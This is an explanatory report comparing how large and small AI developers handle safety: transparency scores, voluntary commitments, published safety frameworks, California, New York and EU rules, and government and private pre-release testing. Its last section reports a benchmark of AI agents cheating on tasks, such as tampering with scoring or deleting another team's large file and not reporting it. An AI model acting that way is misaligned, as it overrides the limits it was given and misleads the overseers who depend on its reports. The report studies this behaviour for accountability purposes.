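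Releasing model weights complicates the relationship further. Stanford HAI also reports on the Openness Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index scores models on how freely people can obtain and use them and how much the developer explains about training. Among the fourteen models shown, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku is last, while Z.ai's GLM-5 is ahead of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and two open-weight models from OpenAI. Z.ai gains points for releasing GLM-5's weights, which lets outsiders study the model but can't be undone.

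Public disclosure can also fall while disclosure to governments rises. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern information that companies share privately. The transparency index gives no credit for test results that only a regulator has seen.

### The promises made to the White House

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous uses, protecting unreleased weights from theft, reporting on their models' limits and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the public record shows that the companies kept these promises.

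They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, a lower rate than for the transparency index, partly because the commitments were vague. For instance, it is unclear what counts as empowering a trust and safety team.

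OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

| Date of signing | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Adobe 50.0%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.3%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

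(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but the averages it reports only work out with 50.0%.)

The first signatories scored 24 points higher on average than those that signed in September 2023. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Size doesn't explain the gap well either, since the later signatories include IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Adobe, all very large companies. Apple scored lowest overall, and Anthropic came second when it was still fairly small.

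Inflection, a chatbot startup, is a useful test because it signed with the first group but lacked the resources of Google or Microsoft. It scored 36.7%, the lowest of the first seven signatories and the same as three of the later ones, so signing early didn't guarantee a high score. Inflection did get one point that OpenAI missed, for giving its trust and safety team real authority. Google was the only other company to get that point.

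A better comparison for size leaves out the top six companies, which average 74.4% and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. Of the other ten, the six publicly traded companies (IBM, Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce, Palantir and Apple) average 42.2%, and the four startups (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) average 38.3%. Without Apple, the publicly traded companies average 48.0%. Size may therefore account for four to ten points, while the gap between the Forum's members and the other ten companies is about 34. The estimate for size is a rough guess because it rests on so few companies.

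Some indicators also fit certain companies better than others. Seven companies got a point for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks, mostly because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. But companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them, which helped text-only developers such as Cohere. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, but Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

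Like the transparency index, the study counts missing evidence as failure, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Still, a small developer that had kept such prominent promises would have had good reason to say so.

### AI Lab Watch and the Berkeley assessment

AI Lab Watch assessed safety more directly, by scoring what companies were doing to prevent catastrophes from future, more powerful AI. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran the site, grouped its criteria into categories. He weighted the criteria and categories by their importance for safety and by how much he could learn about them from the available evidence. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

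The site compared only seven companies, and some of its standards were so demanding that nearly all of them failed. The best score for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse of models offered online was 14%, and three companies scored zero. The best score for preparing to protect weights and code from the most capable state attackers was 5%, and five companies scored zero. Scores this low can't show much of a difference between large and small developers, because even the large ones scored near the bottom. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it doesn't reflect the frameworks that companies rewrote in 2026 or DeepSeek's new investors.

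The University of California, Berkeley published a more recent assessment of AI companies' risk management in April 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the assessment covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they followed its recommended practices to varying degrees. It included no small companies, so it offers no comparison by size.

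## Which companies publish a safety framework and which are obliged to

Trackers record only whether a company has published a safety framework, which is easier to establish than how good the framework is. In December 2025, METR's tracker listed twelve companies with a framework, the same twelve that SaferAI rated. A month earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had counted at least twelve, more than double the number before 2025.

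### What METR counts

METR keeps a list of companies that have published safety frameworks, an idea it proposed itself in 2023. It counts companies that have published a protocol for testing their models for severe risks and for limiting those risks through security, safeguards and accountability. Being listed does not mean that METR considers a framework good, and the frameworks differ a lot in content.

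METR checks each safety framework for nine elements: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, testing that draws out a model's full abilities, a schedule for those tests, accountability, and a plan for updates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 include all nine. Amazon includes eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five, and Cohere four. Magic, a startup, covers more elements than NVIDIA, one of the most valuable companies in the world.

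An element can count as present even if the document contains little about it. METR finds accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, but SaferAI's governance scores for the same companies range from 7% to 49%.

A listing also doesn't show whether a company follows its framework. A tracker would list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in the same way, although they reported different stages of implementation in the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index. OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own.

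### The count for the Seoul signatories

The Seoul commitments allow a fairer comparison than a simple list of companies, because every signatory made the same promise. The companies agreed to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later.

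By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework and six had not. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR does not count as frameworks.

| Type of signatory | Framework published | No framework published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | IBM, Samsung (other documents only) | 6 of 8 |
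| Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | All three | None | 3 of 3 |
| Smaller developers | Cohere, Magic | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai | 2 of 7 |
| State-backed bodies | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute | 1 of 2 |

(01.AI and MiniMax are Chinese startups. The Technology Innovation Institute is a government research body in Abu Dhabi that develops the Falcon models.)

In the first two rows combined, 9 of 11 companies (82%) have published a safety framework, compared with 2 of the 7 smaller developers (29%). If size made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could shrink considerably if a couple more smaller developers published frameworks.

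Country, rather than size, could explain the difference. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai) had published a framework, while two of the four smaller signatories from other countries had. No large Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of country within this group. Alibaba, a very large Chinese company that didn't sign, had no published framework either.

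The count also depends on what a framework must contain to qualify. The Seoul commitments call for thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere. If we count only frameworks with capability thresholds, the total falls from twelve to nine. The large technology groups drop to 4 of 8 and the smaller developers to 1 of 7 (Magic), while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI stay at 3 of 3.

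A company with a small staff can write a framework. Magic published its policy in July 2024, about half a year before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs.

### Changes since December 2025

Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. The latest evidence for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute is the December 2025 count. Therefore, at least 2 of the 7 smaller developers had a published framework in June 2026, assuming that Cohere and Magic kept theirs online, and at most 5 did. Even 5 of 7 (71%) is below the 82% that the larger companies had reached six months earlier. Mistral or Z.ai could have published a framework since June, so none of these figures is a firm count for December 2026.

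Z.ai's answers to the institute's survey describe safety measures that a tracker of published frameworks would miss. The company chose the option that it had published no official framework "(yet)". But it reported that it can return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, had run a live emergency drill in the past year, and has a written emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also claimed to have an internal plan for controlling very advanced AI, which it said it had not published because the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained.

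The institute couldn't check these answers, and a company has an interest in giving favorable ones. The answers are still some evidence that Z.ai has procedures it could write up. If so, publishing a basic framework would take the company little work, and its reason for not doing so is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face the same uncertainty, and they publish a version and then revise it.

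### Company size in American law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty for some companies in January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the law's text as quoted by METR.

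Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties than large ones. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

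California's threshold of 10^26 operations probably exempts many small developers regardless of their revenue. Reaching it on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, released in December 2024. A standard rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per unit of training text) puts V3 at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models may have used far more, though developers seldom publish the figure.

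The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a startup whose revenue first passes the threshold in 2026 has no duty to publish a framework until 2027. The test also exempts a company that spends a billion dollars of investors' money on training but sells very little, no matter how capable its model is.

California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under the same control. xAI is legally a large developer because of its affiliation with SpaceX. Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, so California may count more than DeepSeek's own sales.

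New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature first passed a version that defined a large developer mainly by its spending, with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs for frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with California's test of $500 million in revenue. The change favours well-funded labs with few customers, since many of them could spend $100 million on computing long before they earned $500 million. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

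Revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do, and the computing threshold is a better one. There is a reasonable case for exempting small companies, because the same paperwork takes up a larger share of their time, but a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can surely pay someone to write a framework.

These laws also change what a tracker measures. Before 2026, publishing a framework was voluntary everywhere in the United States. Now the largest American developers have to publish one and smaller ones can choose, so a count taken after January 2026 will show a gap by size even if both groups care equally about safety. The December 2025 count is less affected, although some companies may already have been preparing for the law California passed that September.

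### The EU Code and its small signatories

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek's V3 falls below this threshold too, at about a third of 10^25 operations.

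Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. One of its three chapters, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), deals with severe risks and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they need not publish it in full. A talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, describes the public part as a summary. It also lists four dangers that every framework must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Cohere's public framework leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous models, so it would not meet this requirement if Cohere had a model with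 systemic risk.

Mistral and Cohere both signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, and the other small companies among them include Writer, the German developer Aleph Alpha, the French developer Pleias, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax aren't on the list. If they offer models in the EU, they must still obey the AI Act and show compliance in some other way.

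On this measure, two of the best-known small developers did better than Meta. However, signing can require very little of a small company, because a signatory must write a framework only if it has, or is developing, a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider with no such model, and no plans for one, may sign the safety chapter but doesn't have to. An earlier Commission list had 28 names, eight of them little-known organisations that are no longer listed.

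Mistral may therefore have a framework that it has never made public. If one of its models poses systemic risk, the AI Office should have a copy, and METR and the Future of Life Institute would still be right to record that Mistral has not published one. Mistral may also have no such model and have written no framework.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher amount applies, so the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small companies. For a developer with €100 million in annual turnover, it is 15%.

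The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. Mätzler represents AI providers before the office and describes its approach until then as very cooperative.

The Commission did not release the recipients' names, which would help to show which small companies the EU considers to have systemic-risk models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) quotes the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, and that others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The questions covered protection against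 theft, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. Mistral, like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about recent safety incidents. These are the only companies that the reports identify as having received questions about safety, and both are among the largest. The steps reported so far are requests for information, so enforcement has not yet shown whether any small developer has an adequate framework, or has one at all.

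It may not reveal much soon. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. This matters particularly for small developers, because a company just above 10^25 operations could avoid the whole safety chapter by underestimating the computing power used in its training run.

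### Broken promises and lawful silence

The table brings together the promises and the evidence for developers without a published framework.

| Developer | Promised one at Seoul | Signed the EU Code | Latest evidence that it had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax | Yes | No | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | December 2025 |
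| DeepSeek | No | No | June 2026 |
| Moonshot | No | No | December 2025 |
| Alibaba | No | No | June 2026 |

Mistral and Z.ai broke their commitments to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Neither had done so by the Future of Life Institute's cut-off date, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. The commitments were voluntary, so neither company faces a penalty. A confidential framework would not be enough, because the companies agreed to publish one.

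In Mistral's case, conviction seems a better explanation than lack of staff. The institute cites a February 2026 interview in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". He believes that some large companies exaggerate such fears to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. His position is coherent and may be partly right, but it is hard to reconcile with Mistral's signed commitment to publish a framework on severe risks.

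01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute also missed the deadline. Inflection and 01.AI have a partial excuse, because both stopped competing to build the largest models. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed, and 01.AI turned towards smaller models and business customers in early 2025. A company that no longer trains frontier models has little to put in a framework for them, but it could have published a short statement explaining this.

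DeepSeek and Moonshot are less transparent than Anthropic, but they broke no promise by not publishing a safety framework, because they made no commitment at Seoul and did not sign the Code. California law probably doesn't require them to publish one either, because their training runs or their revenue were too small, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this without figures for both.

Alibaba made no promise either, but its revenue is too large to exempt it. It must publish a framework if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and California's law applies to it. It therefore has the weakest claim to a legal exemption of the developers in the table, and it is the only one of them among the largest companies.

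## Government testing of models before release

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and run most of the tests those frameworks call for. Government testing is one of the few outside checks possible before a model's release. The two main testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI has announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. None of these companies is a smaller developer, but there is little sign that smaller developers have refused testing.

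### How a government test works

The government tests models under voluntary agreements. NIST's May 5, 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version might refuse a question about making a pathogen, so testers would not learn whether the model could answer it. They need to know because attackers may later get around the refusals.

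The testers then measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI leads the unclassified tests, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

UK AISI also studies whether a model might act against its developer's intentions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.7 for this research and for cyber tests, and let it read the model's full written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI showed UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and its policy on biological content.

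Testers report their findings to the developer, which can fix problems before launch and decides which changes to make. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, NIST said that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

The public learns little about the results of government testing. In May 2026 NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, but it didn't list the models or the results, and the total may include tests of models already on the market. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government findings stay internal, and that testers need its approval to publish pre-release results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. Two former officials also said that the White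 House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, which worries critics who want the center's findings kept separate from politics.

Outsiders can usually see which companies take part in government testing, but not how well their models did. Letting officials examine its models counts somewhat in a company's favor, but the officials may have found serious problems.

### Who takes part

Anthropic and OpenAI were CAISI's only announced partners for almost two years. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements name only these five companies, though CAISI may have signed others since.

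Three of the largest companies (Meta, Amazon and Alibaba) and all five of the smaller developers (Mistral, Cohere, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot) are therefore missing from CAISI's list of partners. All five smaller developers are foreign, and all five partners are American or have American owners, so the list can't show whether CAISI leaves companies out because they are small or because they are foreign.

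Small American developers are a better test. Reflection builds open-weight models. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, started Thinking Machines Lab, and a group that included OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, started Safe Superintelligence. None of the three appears in NIST's announcements, and neither does Magic.

These absences have innocent explanations. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that it would release no product before it had built superintelligence, so it would have nothing to submit for a pre-release test. Reflection seems to have good access to the government by another route. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site and so a weak source, relays an Al Jazeera report that Reflection was one of seven companies with Pentagon deals to supply AI for classified networks. Selling to the military is separate from submitting to safety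 tests. Anthropic, for example, has worked with CAISI since 2024 but was not among the seven.

The Future of Life Institute lists UK AISI as a tester of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but not of the other seven models it examined. The institute looked at only one model per company for this, so UK AISI may well have tested other models.

Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't always take part. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. In October, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and had now dropped the request. So the best-documented refusal of a government test comes from one of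 the largest companies, probably at the request of its own government.

### The 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a second route to government testing, limited to hacking ability. Under the order, several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), must build a classified benchmark and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer of such a model for up to 30 days' access before the first outside customers receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

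The agencies finished the detailed framework by August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that developers' participation is voluntary. The White House has kept the text secret. In the autumn it declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

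Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* explains that the 30-day review covers only models that meet the classified benchmark. The framework therefore applies regardless of a company's size. It would cover a startup's model that is very capable at hacking but not a large company's mediocre one. Coverage under California's law, by contrast, depends on computing power and revenue.

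A capability test avoids a weakness of computing thresholds, which is that developers can add dangerous abilities after the main training run with very little extra computing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. But a developer can't measure its model against the test's threshold because the threshold is secret. Companies in regular contact with the NSA can presumably ask about it, which is harder for a startup with no security-cleared staff.

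The NSA's director helps set the standard and makes the final decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the government able to catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres with no stake in the result assess the standards.

The larger gap for small developers is open-weight models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies can submit closed models under the framework, and that its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The same is largely true for DeepSeek and Z.ai, which also release their weights. Yet open-weight models most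 need testing before release because their release can't be reversed.

### The restrictions of summer 2026

The order disclaims any power to require licences, but within ten days, on June 12, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by applying export controls to them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but the American public lost access too. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

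On June 26, two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

No small developer faced such a restriction that summer. The simplest explanation is that none had a model that alarmed the government as much, which has little to do with how carefully small developers work. Export controls don't exempt small American companies, so a startup with a comparable model could face the same treatment. These controls largely don't reach Chinese developers, who build and release their models abroad. Axios reports that American officials have considered other tools for them, such as trade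 blacklists and conditions on companies that host Chinese models.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the ban on Anthropic's models apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and involved no formal test or agreed threshold. By then, Anthropic had worked with CAISI for almost two years. A small developer deciding whether to volunteer for tests could reasonably conclude that cooperation offers little protection from sudden government action.

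In September the administration turned to outside audits. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They promised to hire an independent external auditor to check their internal controls and to set up a board committee to read the results. If they keep the promise, the largest companies will extend their lead over smaller ones on outside scrutiny, though partly because of which companies took part in the accord.

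### Outside testing, company by company

Developers can also hire private testers. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on who had tested each company's leading model before release. It also looked for bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Access reported | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
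| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased versions, with written reasoning | Unsafe behaviour, up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, individual experts | Version without safety training or filters | Biological risks, $25,000 (April to June 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Version with safety filters off | AI flaws and abuse, up to $20,000 |
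| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Scale AI and four others | Version without safety training or filters | Privacy and security flaws only, up to $30,000 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | — | Conventional security flaws only |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned | — | None found |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | — | None found |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | — | None found |
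| Mistral, Large 3 | None found | — | None found |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all had outsiders test their models. There is no evidence that Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral did, but there is also none for Alibaba, despite its size. Nationality fits the pattern about as well as size does, since four of the five American developers had outside tests and there is no evidence that any of the four foreign ones did. Nine companies are too few to show whether size or nationality matters more.

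xAI's blank is probably out of date. Its card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, about six months before its agreement with CAISI, so later Grok models may have gone through government tests.

The tests of the large companies' models are also less independent than the table suggests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay outside testers, though CAISI, UK AISI and METR have no financial ties to OpenAI. Both companies told the institute that payment never depends on the findings, but both have the final say on what their own published reports include about the results. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and the institute found no information on whether Meta's testers were financially independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developers or by firms they choose.

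Outside testers also get little time. The longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving any outside tester was between two and three weeks. Testing before public release can still come late. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after GPT-5.5 was in broad internal use, when a model able to steal data or sabotage code might already have had the chance to do so. Meta's testers finished before Muse Spark was in broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't specify whether their testers finished before or after broad internal use.

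The institute also asked whether independent experts had reviewed each company's own safety tests, including the reported results, the quality of the methods and the company's interpretation. It found no such review at any of the nine companies, so small developers don't trail large ones on this measure. Illinois will introduce a similar requirement in 2028, when large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with their safety framework duties. That will probably create a difference by size.

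### Why small developers are missing

CAISI has good reason to concentrate on a few companies. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and it has had no permanent director for months. It completed roughly two evaluations a month between August 2024 and May 2026. It makes sense for an office with so little money to start with the most capable models, and the Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. CAISI may never contact a startup whose model is a year behind theirs, even if the startup is willing to have it tested.

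Chinese developers face a political barrier too. CAISI's mission includes assessing "adversary" systems for hidden weaknesses and malicious behaviour, and it examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a rival's product after the model's release in June 2026. It seems very unlikely that Z.ai would send CAISI an unreleased model with the safeguards removed, or that the Chinese government would allow it. Chinese developers also answer to regulators at home, so their absence from American and British testing doesn't mean that no government reviews their models.

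Mistral and Cohere are not American, but neither is from a country that the US government treats as an adversary, and CAISI's published mission does not rule out an agreement with them. Nationality is an even weaker explanation for their absence from British testing, since UK AISI regularly tests models from American companies. Lower capability, a lack of interest on either side, or an unpublicised test could all explain their absence.

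There is almost no direct evidence of whether small developers are willing to have their models tested. In its announcements, NIST doesn't mention any small developer requesting or refusing a test. If a company asked for a test and got no reply, neither it nor CAISI would have much reason to publicize that. A small developer's absence from government testing is therefore poor evidence that it is careless.

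The lack of private testing is stronger evidence of a lag, because a developer can hire a tester without being invited. Small companies do have some excuse, since specialist testers are few and may have little time for a new client with a small budget. Apollo Research worked on three of the four externally tested models for which the institute names private firms or government bodies, and SecureBio and Irregular each worked on two. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing of models with systemic risk, but exempts a developer that can't find a qualified tester after reasonable efforts, or whose model is comparable to one already shown to be safe. Mistral signed the Code, so it may have to get Large 3 tested, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the model falls outside the rule.

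Lack of money is a weaker excuse for not running a bug bounty. OpenAI's top prize was $25,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model, and a developer pays only when someone succeeds. The developer does need staff to read the reports, and a bounty is less useful once a model's weights are public. But the developer could still use the reports to improve its next model, or run the bounty before releasing the weights.

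Among the small developers, the evidence is clearest for Z.ai, which said in the institute's survey that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so they may have commissioned tests they never made public.

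## How models from large and small developers behave in tests

A developer can keep its safety documents private, but anyone with access to a model can test how it behaves. On December 1, 2026, the American AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a broad comparison that scores models on 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). One benchmark measures how often models cheat when they work as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with tools such as a file system or a web browser.

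### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

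| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Z.ai, Moonshot, Nvidia and others | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
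| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The smaller developers in this test are Z.ai and Moonshot. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch report, ranks their open-weight models and Nvidia's among the worst. Even the best open-weight model cheated about four times as often as Anthropic's two newest models. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, closed models with very rich owners, did worse than all four open-weight models.

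Google's best and worst models are 55 points apart, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and the worst open-weight model. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation than the Gemini 4 models and belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. A company's size is therefore a poor guide to how any one of its products will behave, and a buyer who picked Google for its resources could end up with the worst model in the table.

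Small differences near the top don't mean much either. Gray Swan's error range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's models did badly, so there is no obvious sign that this relationship helped them.

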